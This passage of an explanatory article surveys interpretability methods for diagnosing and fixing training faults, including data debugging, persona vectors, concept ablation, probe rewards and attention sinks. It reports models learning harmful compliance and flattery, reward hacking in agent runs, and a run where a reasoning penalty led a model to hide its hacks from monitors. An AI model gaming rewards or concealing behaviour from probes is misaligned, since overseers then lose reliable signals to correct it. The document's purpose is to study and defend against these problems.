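A similarity of 1 means a pair differs in exactly the same direction as the fault, and 0 means the two are unrelated. The top pair scored 0.59. In each of the top five pairs, the preferred response complied with an explicit or insulting request that the rejected response refused.

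Before retraining, Aranguri and Xiao added the vector b to the earlier version's activations. The model then complied with harmful requests, but only if they came with a formatting instruction. The vector therefore captured this particular fault and not just a general willingness to comply.

They then removed the 30,000 highest-ranked of 378,000 pairs and repeated the DPO training. On 120 prompts from real users, harmful responses fell by 63%. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead reduced harmful responses by 78%, with a small loss on school maths. The responses in the dataset came from 20 language models, and removing every pair that involved one of the four worst reduced harmful responses by 84%. This last method is less selective, though, and would discard more than a third of the data if the 20 models contributed equally.

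Aranguri and Xiao compared the vector with two other ways to rank the pairs. One, a gradient-based method called LESS, finds pairs that would change the parameters in the same way as examples of the fault. The other used an AI judge, GPT-5-mini, to score how much more toxic the preferred response was than the rejected one. The vector gave the best results when they removed 30,000 pairs, but the other two methods did better at the smallest number tested.

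Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the vector, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge. The $30 doesn't include the cost of finding the 150 prompts. According to the paper, that search involved sampling 100 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, with and without a formatting instruction, from both versions of the model, and scoring them all with GPT-5-mini. That is 3.2 million responses, more than four times as many as the judge scored to rank the dataset. The gradient method, LESS, used the same 150 prompts, so it shares this cost, but the judge didn't need them.

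The repair still does well on the four tests for a useful finding. The diagnosis came first, and a different vector would have picked out different pairs. The repair worked better than two serious alternatives and than removing pairs at random. Filtering left scores for maths and instruction-following about the same, though needless refusals rose slightly. But the researchers had first noticed the fault in a collection of user prompts, so they needed the vector only to find its source.

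### Predicting the lesson before training

Bhalla and colleagues, also at Goodfire, started from a dataset and tried to list what it would teach, without naming a behaviour in advance. They used Dolci, Ai2's preference data for its Olmo 3 models, which has 259,842 usable pairs. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a version of Llama 3.1 8B that was ready for DPO. Single features are often too narrow to describe a behaviour, so they grouped features that tend to be active together into 814 clusters.

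For each pair i, they ran both responses through the model. Let c and r be the shares of tokens in the preferred and the rejected response on which feature g is active. The feature counts as present in a response if its share is above 1%:

b(i, g) = [c > 0.01] − [r > 0.01]

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The score u(i, m) for cluster m is the average of b(i, g) over the features g in that cluster.

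They also sorted the pairs into 512 topics according to which clusters were active in either response, ignoring which response had won. Sorting by the winner would have made the next step circular. For every topic k and cluster m, they then computed:

Δ(k, m) = (average u inside topic k) − (average u in all other topics)

Suppose a cluster contains ten features related to refusing. In one pair, six are present only in the rejected response, one only in the preferred response and three in both. Then u = (1 − 6) / 10 = −0.5. If u also averages −0.5 over requests presented as fiction but only −0.1 elsewhere, Δ is −0.4, and training should make the model less likely to refuse such requests. Subtracting the average elsewhere matters because preferred responses may be longer, and longer responses contain more features of most kinds.

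The researchers kept only the results with the same sign in both halves of the data. A typical topic contains about 400 pairs, so an engineer can read a good sample of the examples behind a prediction.

A second analysis groups the pairs by prompt content. This can separate data that rewards refusing dangerous requests from data that rewards refusing harmless ones. Counting refusals across the whole dataset would combine the two.

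Bhalla and colleagues checked the predictions by comparing the model's responses before and after DPO. The first analysis predicted the changes in the feature clusters with an R² of 0.9, so it accounted for 90% of the variation between them. The prompt-based analysis reached 0.58. Its groups often make up only about 0.1% of the data, so their effect on the model is harder to see.

An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but the test was favourable. The prompts came from Dolci itself, and the same autoencoder measured both the prediction and the outcome, so both miss any behaviour it can't represent. DPO is also designed to make a model's answers more like the preferred responses, so counting words or asking a language model to compare the preferred and rejected responses might predict a lot too. Goodfire argues that a language model can only guess what another model will learn, while activations measure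 it directly. That is plausible, but the published comparison includes neither baseline, so it doesn't test this claim.

The specific discoveries are more persuasive than the R². After DPO on Dolci, the model complied more often with harmful requests presented as fiction. It gave many more links in answers on sensitive topics, almost all of them invented. It praised users for nonsensical ideas about physics, although its flattery in general had hardly changed. It also began responding enthusiastically to fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and the fish die. Developers do test for harmful compliance, but they would not have thought to test for a change in how the model responds to this kind of fan fiction.

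### Changing what the model learns

An engineer who knows which concept the data wrongly rewards can remove the pairs responsible, or keep them and correct the reward. The correction, called reward shaping, is:

r′ = r − λs

Here s measures how strongly a response expresses the unwanted concept, and λ sets the size of the correction. In the earlier example, subtracting the 0.4 that came from bold type leaves an advantage of 0.6, so the preferred response ends up 3.3 times as likely as the other instead of 7.4 times.

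Two other methods supply the unwanted concept from outside during training, so that the model has less need to learn it. One steers the activations towards the concept, and the other, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction that asks for it. For both, the loss on a pair becomes:

−log σ(βD + λA)

A pair's effect on the model is proportional to 1 − σ(βD + λA), where the function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. D is how far training has already raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and A is how much the steering or the instruction favours the preferred response. At the start D is 0, so without a correction this factor is 0.5. If λA is 2, the factor drops to about 0.12, and the model learns much less from that pair.

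Bhalla and colleagues tried to repair the weakened refusals in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones, and it kept much of DPO's gain in general ability. A larger λ could also make a model more cautious than the data alone would, which filtering can't do. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement. Steering towards refusal on the preferred responses partly backfired. The refusal direction had less effect on the trained model, apparently because the model had learned to counteract the steering.

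The narrower faults were harder to fix. The researchers tried to reduce the invented links, the physics flattery, the fan fiction and a tendency to recognise which benchmark a question came from. The best method for each fault reduced it only partially, and only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Goodfire expects that removing the invented links will require other methods, such as rewriting the data or using the model's own features as rewards.

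The problem seems to be that DPO was strengthening what the model had already learned. On general tests of flattery, the model scored high even before DPO. A stronger correction brought the score back to roughly that level, and a very strong one only reduced the model's accuracy. The researchers also filtered the fan fiction out of the preference data, but the model still became somewhat more willing to write it. They then found many more such stories in the data for an earlier training stage.

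Concepts that occur together are also hard to target separately. When the researchers targeted one kind of formatting, such as bold type, most methods also reduced others, such as tables and emojis. The reward formula treats concepts as independent, but these kinds of formatting tend to occur together.

### Planted goblins and real ones

Bhalla and colleagues also planted a fault by altering about 5% of the data for both fine-tuning and DPO so that the responses included the word "goblin". The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to benchmark questions, and each of the four methods greatly reduced how often it did so.

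Goodfire presents this as evidence that it can both find and fix a fault. The paper's experiment is mainly evidence for the fix, because the researchers built their goblin direction from examples they had written for that purpose. A text search could also find the word "goblin". *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that planted behaviours vary widely in how easily interpretability tools can read them, depending on the training method and how researchers generated the data.

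The goblin joke refers to a real case. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

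The habit grew stronger with GPT-5.4, so OpenAI checked where the mentions of goblins came from. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions. On average, its responses contained about 78 times as many mentions as other ChatGPT responses.

OpenAI then examined outputs from reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model produces answers and a reward signal scores them. With help from Codex, its coding agent, it compared answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets.

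That reward applied only under the Nerdy personality, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that personality. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which the reward made goblins more common in the model's outputs, some of those outputs became fine-tuning data, and the next model learned the habit from them. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

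OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so in Codex it needed an instruction not to mention goblins.

Internal tools might have found the cause sooner, because nobody would have needed to think of the word "goblin" first. An engineer could pair high-scoring and low-scoring answers to the same task, run them through the model and list the features associated with higher scores. A feature for mythical creatures might well appear on that list.

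However, Bhalla and colleagues' first analysis could easily miss it. That analysis counts a feature only if it is active on more than 1% of a response's tokens, and one "little goblin" in a 500-token answer wouldn't reach that threshold. Averaging over a cluster would weaken the signal further. Their prompt-based analysis would have a better chance because it can use a feature's peak activation instead.

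Simpler tools could also have detected the change. A routine comparison of word frequencies between model versions would flag a 175% rise in "goblin" even if nobody had thought to look for that word. For less literal changes, *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model comparing two models' outputs did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders. OpenAI had a clear measurement in November but didn't pursue it for months. The delay seems to have come mostly from not auditing the rewards, and either kind of tool would have helped if OpenAI had been running it routinely.

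### Tests from outside Goodfire

Goodfire is building predictive data debugging into Silico, a product it sells to people who train models, so outside tests are important. Ai2 (2026) published an approving account of the work, which used Ai2's data and models, but didn't repeat the experiments.

Other groups have had some success with related methods. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) scored training examples by how far their activations pointed along a chosen direction, such as one for "evil" behaviour. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions, a standard gradient-based method. The results were often about as good. But Kowal also co-wrote *Anatomy of Post-Training*, so this support isn't fully independent. *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, a 2026 conference paper, also favours working with activations, arguing that parameter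 gradients are noisy and take a lot of computation.

Rosser and Lee present the most sceptical evidence in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They first tested several filtering methods on an easy case, a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on this mixture made a model broadly misaligned. They used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove before retraining.

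| Method of choosing | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| Gradients (EK-FAC) | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activation differences, adapted from Goodfire | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| AI judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |

The activation-based methods again did better than gradients, but this time the AI judge did better than all of them. This may differ from the OLMo 2 result because bad financial advice is easier to recognise than the examples behind OLMo 2's fault. The judge was the most expensive method, though, so a developer with a very large dataset might still prefer a probe.

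Rosser and Lee then applied the same methods to ordinary fine-tuning data for Olmo 3. They chose seven behaviours, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of a question and telling users their feelings are valid. For most behaviours, removing the 10% of examples that a method ranked highest worked no better than removing a random 10%. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained anything like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the data didn't make the model say it less. Even deleting all the bold markers from the training data didn't reduce the share of answers with bold type.

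Training on coding problems alone also brought out most of the behaviours. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned them as parts of an assistant character, and that almost any assistant-like data brings out the whole character. If so, no small set of examples is responsible for the behaviours, so even a perfect ranking of the training data couldn't find one. This also fits Goodfire's difficulties with flattery and fan fiction.

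Rosser and Lee's experiment is only an indirect test of predictive data debugging, though, because it used 1% of the dataset and trained a small add-on instead of the full model. Subtracting a rejected response is also central to both of Goodfire's methods, and fine-tuning examples don't have one.

Filtering clearly reduced only one behaviour, refusal, which returned when Rosser and Lee added the top-ranked examples to the coding data. Goodfire's two best repairs also concerned refusals, so they may be weak evidence of how well its methods would work on other faults.

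## Can internal signals guide training itself?

Rosser and Lee found that removing the examples that seem to teach a habit doesn't always remove the habit. An engineer can instead keep the data and use knowledge of the model's internals to change what the model learns from it. Researchers have tried adding a term to the loss, adding a vector to the activations, removing directions from the activations, and rewarding answers that a probe scores highly. The last method is the most controversial, because a model may learn to fool the probe.

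### What ordinary training misses in multiplication

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers without writing out the intermediate steps. With 80,800 training examples, it got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of the whole answers. A 12-layer model did no better.

The same small architecture reached 100% accuracy with a method called implicit chain of thought. At first, every training example includes the written working. Each pass through the data then removes eight more tokens of it, until the model has to go straight from question to answer. So the architecture can represent multiplication, but ordinary training doesn't find the solution.

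To see what it misses, number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, and call them a(i) and b(j). Long multiplication computes digit k of the answer like this:

s(k) = sum of a(i) · b(j) over all pairs with i + j = k

ĉ(k) = s(k) + r(k−1)

c(k) = ĉ(k) mod 10

r(k) = ⌊ĉ(k) / 10⌋

Here c(k) is the digit, r(k) is the carry and ĉ(k) is the running sum. For 47 × 68, the steps are:

| Position k | Products s(k) | Carry in | Running sum ĉ(k) | Digit | Carry out |
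|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7×8 = 56 | 0 | 56 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 7×6 + 4×8 = 74 | 5 | 79 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 4×6 = 24 | 7 | 31 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | none | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The answer is 3196. The model needs only the running sum to produce a digit and the next carry. But when both factors have four digits, the answer's fourth digit from the right already depends on ten products, which use digits from across the whole question.

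Bai and colleagues changed one digit of the question at a time and measured the effect on the logits of each answer digit. In the successful model, the answer digits depended on the right parts of the question. The failed model had learned the digits at the two ends of the answer but never the four in the middle, and some of those dependencies were missing for the middle digits. Linear probes recovered the running sum much more accurately from the successful model. Its first layer computed products of digit pairs and stored them at various token positions, and its second layer fetched the products it needed.

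The repair was to make the model predict the running sum during training. Bai and colleagues attached a linear readout z to each of two second-layer attention heads and added its error to the usual loss:

L = L(next token) + λ · average of (z(h, k) − ĉ(k))²

The average covers both heads h and all eight answer digits k, and λ sets the weight of the extra term. The two-layer model then reached 99% accuracy.

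Bai and colleagues designed the loss after this finding, but the running sum comes from school arithmetic, so anyone who knows long multiplication could have written the loss without studying a network. The analysis confirmed that the failed model lacked the running sum and suggested where to attach the readouts. They don't test whether attaching the readouts elsewhere would work as well. The extra loss also supplies intermediate results as training labels, much as implicit chain of thought does, and the model trained with implicit chain of thought already got every answer right.

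*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes the diagnosis, arguing that the long-range dependencies come from writing the digits in a single line. Laying out the products in a two-dimensional grid makes each step involve only nearby values, and a model with 321 parameters can then do the task. That solution came from studying multiplication instead of transformers. Bai and colleagues concede that their loss is specific to this task, though they expect that more general remedies exist.

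### Adding a trait so that the model doesn't learn it

For most unwanted behaviour, there is no formula like the one for the running sum. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to find a direction for a character trait, such as being evil, flattering users or making things up. Starting from a description of the trait, a language model writes prompts that bring out the trait or its opposite. The model under study answers them, and a judge keeps the answers that fit. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers:

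v = h̄(trait) − h̄(opposite)

Anthropic fine-tuned two open models on data that gave them bad traits, such as wrong answers to maths problems. Subtracting the persona vector after training reduced the traits but also lowered scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. The more surprising method, preventative steering, adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards:

h′ = h + εv

Here ε sets the strength of the added vector. Adding the vector during training limited the traits with little or no loss on MMLU. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine, because the added vector reduces how much the weights must change during training to produce the trait.

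As a simplified example, let x be the activation's position along v, and suppose the loss is ½(x − 3)², so the data fits best at x = 3. If x starts at 1, training pushes it upwards with a strength of 3 − 1 = 2. If the engineer adds 1, later layers receive 2 and the push falls to 1. If the engineer adds 5, later layers receive 6 and the push becomes −3, so training moves the model away from the trait. x settles at −2, because −2 + 5 = 3. When the engineer removes the vector, the model has less of the trait than it started with.

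Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, measured the direction of this push in four models by computing the cosine between v and the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. On data that taught a trait, ordinary training pushed towards the trait, while preventative steering reversed the push. Forcing the sign of the gradient's component along v changed how much of the trait the model learned, as the explanation predicts. But removing that component only weakened the protection, so something else must also contribute.

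They also compared preventative steering with inoculation prompting, a simpler method that asks for the trait in the prompt. Anthropic researchers regard preventative steering as a variant of inoculation prompting that changes activations instead of prompts. Grant and colleagues tested both on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and another model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for evil. To test a harmless trait, they used a version of the data with every response in capital letters.

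| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Vector added | Prompt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil score, moderately evil data | 34.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Evil score, intensely evil data | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| Capital letters learned (%) | 99.4 | 50.8 | 54.8 |

The choice of vector matters. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the evil score in place, and a vector for flattery left 95%. But the right vector also made the model learn only about half of the harmless habit of using capital letters. Stronger settings of either method blocked nearly all the evil and the capital letters too.

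The table gives little reason to prefer the vector, since a prompt did about as well and requires no access to activations. Prompts can also work better than the table shows. Grant and colleagues drew each prompt from a set of three to match the two methods' side effects, whereas earlier work had used a single fixed prompt. With single prompts, the average flattery score was 5.6, compared with 41.1 for the set of three and 94.1 with no protection.

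The vector worked better than single prompts when the model already had the trait. In a moderately evil model trained on more moderately evil data, the vector lowered the score by 28.2 points compared with ordinary training, while single prompts lowered it by 4.8. The simplified example predicts a reduction like this when the added vector is strong enough to reverse the push.

Later results are less reassuring. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), fine-tuning raised the expression of bad traits from 4–34% to 89–100%, and preventative steering suppressed them only partly. Steering also affected how models handled harmful requests, apparently because persona vectors overlap with refusal. Most of these side effects made the models safer, except in a test of flattery in a Llama model. Each result comes from a single run.

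Persona vectors can also be used to screen data before training, an idea that predictive data debugging develops further. Anthropic scored conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real chats, by how much each one should strengthen a trait. Models trained on the highest-scoring conversations showed more of the trait than models trained on random ones, and the lowest-scoring conversations usually had the opposite effect. The pattern persisted after a language model removed the conversations that openly showed the trait. Less obvious examples included requests for romantic roleplay, which activated the flattery vector, and answers to vague questions, which encouraged models to make things up.

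### Taking a concept away during training

kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, tried the opposite approach. Their method, CAFT, removes the unwanted concept throughout fine-tuning:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way, and subtract the original model's activations from the new model's.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the directions in which these differences vary most.
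3. Read the texts that lie furthest along each direction, and choose the directions that seem to represent the unwanted concept.
4. Fine-tune the original model again with those directions removed.

Sparse autoencoder features can replace the principal components. If the columns of Q are the chosen directions, at right angles to each other and of length 1, the removal is:

h′ = h − QQᵀh

This step also removes the gradient's component along Q during backpropagation. Training therefore can't use what the activations contain in those directions, and it gets no signal to change it. After training, the model runs without the removal.

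The researchers tested CAFT on emergent misalignment in models trained to write insecure code. Some of the directions they removed were active on text about crime, violence or secrets. The share of misaligned answers fell by a factor of 18 in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and by a factor of 6 in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Both models could still write insecure code.

This study makes better comparisons than many of its kind. Training on fewer examples also reduces misalignment, but CAFT left much less misalignment when the models' code was equally vulnerable. Directions chosen by researchers worked better than random directions or those ranked highest automatically. The fix therefore depends on which directions the researchers identify, and the method requires training the model twice and reading a lot of text.

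CAFT also worked on some tasks where every training example contained a misleading clue. In one, the model had to choose a grammatically correct pronoun without relying on stereotypes about gender and profession. On tests that reversed the clue, accuracy rose from nearly 0% to nearly 100% in some cases. CAFT failed on a task that mixed questions about subject-verb agreement with questions about pronouns, because the researchers couldn't isolate features for such similar concepts.

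Surprisingly, adding a concept during training and removing it can both stop a model from learning it. This is probably because both methods make strengthening the model's own version of the concept less useful for training. Preventative steering already supplies the concept, while CAFT stops the concept from helping with the task.

kh4dien and colleagues think that examples of good behaviour would probably fix emergent misalignment better, as OpenAI's few hundred harmless examples did. CAFT is meant for cases where a developer can't produce such examples or can't observe the bad behaviour in tests. They also warn that a model might find another way to represent the removed concept.

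Results from later studies differ on how serious that problem is. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing one set of directions during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, and the rate was only 0.024% after a second pass through the data. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. But in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, applying CAFT to five directions taken from the activation differences reduced the traces of fine-tuning only modestly.

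*BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalised chosen SAE features for moving in the direction associated with misalignment. This worked at first, but misalignment returned during prolonged fine-tuning, apparently by other routes. A short fine-tuning run may therefore make any of these methods look more durable than it is. Penalising more features usually reduced misalignment further, but the model also learned less of the intended task.

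### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Invented facts are harder to train away, because a developer must first know which claims are false. Checking each claim with a web search is too expensive for reinforcement learning, which scores huge numbers of answers. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes on the model's activations to do most of this checking.

They started with Gemma 3 12B and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the answers with web searches, and its verdicts served as labels for four probes. One finds factual claims, one estimates whether a claim is invented, and the other two judge retractions and corrections. Training then works like this:

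1. The model answers a question, and the first two probes flag doubtful claims.
2. For each flagged claim, the model decides whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a response.
3. A frozen copy of the original model processes that response, and the relevant probe scores the copy's activations.
4. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights to earn higher rewards.

The reward for a retraction or correction is:

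R = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original model judges legibility and relevance in words, so the model can't earn much with unreadable or off-topic text that happens to score well on the probe. After 360 training steps, Prasad and colleagues reported 58% fewer hallucinations. But most of that reduction isn't in the trained weights:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points | Probes needed after training? |
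|---|---|---|
| The trained model invents less by itself | 10 | No |
| Inserted corrections improve the rest of the answer | 35 | Yes |
| Corrections and retractions resolve individual claims | 13 | Yes |

Where the original model would invent 100 claims, the new weights without the probes should produce about 90. Reducing that to 42 requires running the probes while the model writes and inserting corrections into the answer. The 58% reduction also includes the effect of best-of-32 selection, in which the model writes 32 responses to each flagged claim and the probes help choose one. Selection accounts for only a small part of the reduction, so most of the run-time gain comes from finding doubtful claims and putting the corrections where the model can read them.

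Some of this gain didn't need reinforcement learning either. The original Gemma, with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, had a total reduction of roughly 31%. Goodfire's summary of the work, *Features as Rewards*, attributes 24.9 points of that to the effect on the rest of the answer. A developer might reasonably install the probes first and decide later whether to train the model.

The probes seem to extract information that the model doesn't output when prompted. When choosing among 256 responses from the original Gemma, they beat Gemma's written ratings by nearly 15 percentage points. However, the probes were trained on Gemini's fact-checked labels, while Gemma was only given a prompt, so a text-based reward model trained on the same labels would be a fairer baseline.

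Computing rewards with probes for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 for Gemini with web search. The lower figure covers only the rewards, not the Gemini labels needed to train the probes.

Side effects were small. MMLU accuracy fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, other benchmarks barely changed, and Gemini rated the new model's answers better 50.9% of the time. Answers contained as many factual claims as before when no corrections were inserted, so the model hadn't simply become vague. With corrections inserted, the number of claims fell by about 7%, and in rare cases repeated corrections made the text degenerate.

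### Will the model learn to fool the probe?

Suppose an engineer trains a probe to detect dishonesty and adds its score to the loss. Training can lower the score by making the model more honest, or by changing the activations so that the probe no longer detects dishonesty. If later layers adapt to the change, the model's behaviour stays the same. The engineer has then lost a useful detector and may not notice, because the score is low.

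In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Thomas McGrath accepts that naive versions of this method fail in this way. He also expects a model to find a new way to express a concept if an engineer merely deletes the matching part of the gradient. Goodfire therefore tries to avoid working against what the model learns from the data. In the hallucination experiment, no gradient passes through the probe, and the frozen copy's activations change only if the trained model writes different text, so the trained model earns no reward for hiding something in its own activations.

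Prasad and colleagues also found, in a comparison with one random seed, that the reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's. Gemini judged more of the corrections successful as training went on. This is better evidence that the model was not mainly learning to fool the probes, which would have raised their scores without this improvement.

The frozen copy blocks only one way for the model to exploit the probe, though. The model could still learn to write false corrections that the copy represents as true, much as models learn to exploit ordinary reward models. Gemini's checks would catch many of these, but not errors that Gemini also made when it labelled the probes' training data. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more optimisation could change the result. For now, the evidence supports using this kind of probe on claims that someone can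 check independently. It gives much less support for using one to detect hidden intentions, where there may be no reliable outside check to show that the probe has stopped working.

An accident at Google shows how this can go wrong with text. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run that wasn't part of any production model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the intended task) to the model's written reasoning. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model didn't mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause.

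This is good evidence that training can remove a warning sign without removing the behaviour. Activations may be harder to disguise, since a model has to compute any shortcut it takes but often doesn't have to write about it. Still, the unlearning methods that Shone and Dunlap studied mostly hid knowledge instead of removing it, so there is no reason to assume that activations are safe from the same problem.

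An internal reward can also fail even when the model has had no chance to adapt to it. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* used SAE features to choose among a robot model's possible actions, without training the model further. The chosen actions had much higher feature rewards than randomly chosen ones, but the robot didn't succeed more often. The features were related to the task but apparently didn't measure success well.

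Even if the probes still work after being used in training, they are less convincing as an independent safety test. McGrath suggests using separate tools for the two jobs, with ones that need little compute, such as SAEs, for training and slower, more thorough ones for testing. McGrath concedes that tools built on the same assumptions may share blind spots, and that developers would have to test any such arrangement extensively before using it on a frontier model.

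### Watching without rewarding

A developer can avoid much of this risk by using a probe only to monitor training. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) identifies a direction that accompanies reward hacking, using the same kind of subtraction as for persona vectors on examples from simple synthetic code. To check what the direction means, the researchers looked for internet text that activated it strongly. They found passages about computer makers designing machines to do well on speed tests and about an AI system that cheated by hiding information in images.

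Goodfire reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three leading open models and three benchmarks for AI agents. These figures include less dramatic behaviour, such as reasoning about hidden tests and copying a memorised solution. The probes caught cases that a language model reading the written reasoning had missed, and they also worked well on data outside their training set. They need little enough compute to run continuously, whereas having a second language model read every transcript would be very expensive.

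When a probe raises an alarm, a developer can pause the run or inspect the task. Many alarms on the same task may mean that the task is impossible or its grader is faulty. The developer can then repair it before training continues. Anthropic found such tasks in the training of Mythos 5. Repairing a task removes an incentive to cheat without rewarding the model for a lower probe score. Developers could still favor models that evade the probe if they repeatedly chose training settings because they produced fewer alarms, so they would need to check some of the unflagged runs as well.

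## What did the discovery of attention sinks change in transformer design?

The repairs described so far change one model or one training run. If the same odd mechanism appears in nearly every transformer, changing the architecture may make more sense. Attention sinks, tokens that draw heavy attention while carrying little relevant information, are a good test of this idea. Researchers have traced several faults to them, and some developers have since changed how attention works in large production models.

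*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 210 studies, reports attention sinks in many kinds of transformer. In a language model, the sink is usually the first token, whatever that token is. In an image model, it tends to be a piece of plain background.

### Why unused attention collects on one token

Softmax turns a head's scores into weights that are all positive and add up to 1. A head that looks for the subject of a verb still has to assign weights that add up to 1 when the text contains no verb. Spreading the attention evenly would add an average of irrelevant information to the residual stream. During training, the head instead learns to give nearly all the weight to a token whose value vector (the information the head copies from it) is close to zero.

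Suppose a head gives four tokens the scores 8, 0, 0 and 0. Since e⁸ is about 2,981, the first token gets 2,981 / 2,984, or 99.9% of the weight, and the others get about 0.03% each. If the first token's value is 0.01 and the others' values are 1, the head's output is about 0.011, so the head is almost switched off. Equal weights would give an output of about 0.75.

This gets harder in longer texts. With 1,000 other tokens at a score of 0, a score of 8 gives the first token only 75% of the weight, and getting back to 99.9% would take a score of about 13.8. No finite score makes the other weights exactly zero, so some pressure to widen the gap remains during training.

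Large gaps go together with massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates of a few tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced these activations through Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. One or two early layers write the huge values into the residual stream, where they stay until a layer near the end cancels them by adding values of opposite sign.

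The rescaling before each attention layer then removes most of the differences between these tokens. For example, the vectors (3000, 1, −2) and (3000, −4, 5) both become almost exactly (1, 0, 0). Tokens with massive activations therefore give a head nearly identical inputs, whatever words they stand for, and the head can learn a query that always matches them. The first token acquires these activations reliably because it can attend only to itself, so attention transforms it the same way in every prompt. In Llama 2 7B, 99.65% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

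### Keeping the first four tokens

A chatbot that runs for days can't store the keys and values of every token it has read. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that when models save memory by keeping only the most recent tokens, many collapse once the first tokens are dropped. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. On a 65,000-token book, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it kept the first four and the latest 1,020.

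Dropping the first tokens removes most of the softmax denominator, so the attention that had gone to them shifts to tokens that would normally receive almost none. To check that the content of the first tokens didn't matter, Xiao and colleagues replaced them with line breaks, and perplexity rose only to 5.60.

Keeping the first tokens prevents the collapse without any training. In a continuous stream of easy science questions, Llama-2-70B-Chat answered 91.37% correctly with the first tokens kept and 0.12% without them. It scored 91.29% when it received the questions one at a time. The method ran up to 22.2 times as fast as the only baseline of acceptable quality, which recomputes the recent keys and values for every new token. However, the model still can't use anything that has left the window. The effect of dropping the first tokens also varies a lot between models, and Falcon-7B's perplexity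 rose only from 12.12 to 17.90.

Xiao and colleagues then asked whether a model could have a proper place for unused attention from the start. They trained three models with 160 million parameters. One was ordinary, one had a learned sink token at the start of every training example, and one used a proposal by Evan Miller called softmax-off-by-one, which adds 1 to the denominator. The last two ideas are related to a more general formula:

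weight of token i = e^(xᵢ) / (e^s + Σⱼ e^(xⱼ))

Here the x's are the scores, and s is the score of an imaginary token whose value vector is zero. Softmax-off-by-one sets s to 0. If s is 8 and four real tokens all score 0, each gets about 0.03% of the weight, so the head outputs almost nothing without using a real token as a sink.

With one initial token kept, perplexity was 18.49 for the ordinary model, 19.90 for the off-by-one model and 18.01 for the sink-token model. The first two needed more initial tokens to reach about 18. So the dedicated token ended the dependence on the first tokens, but the off-by-one model's fixed extra term did not.

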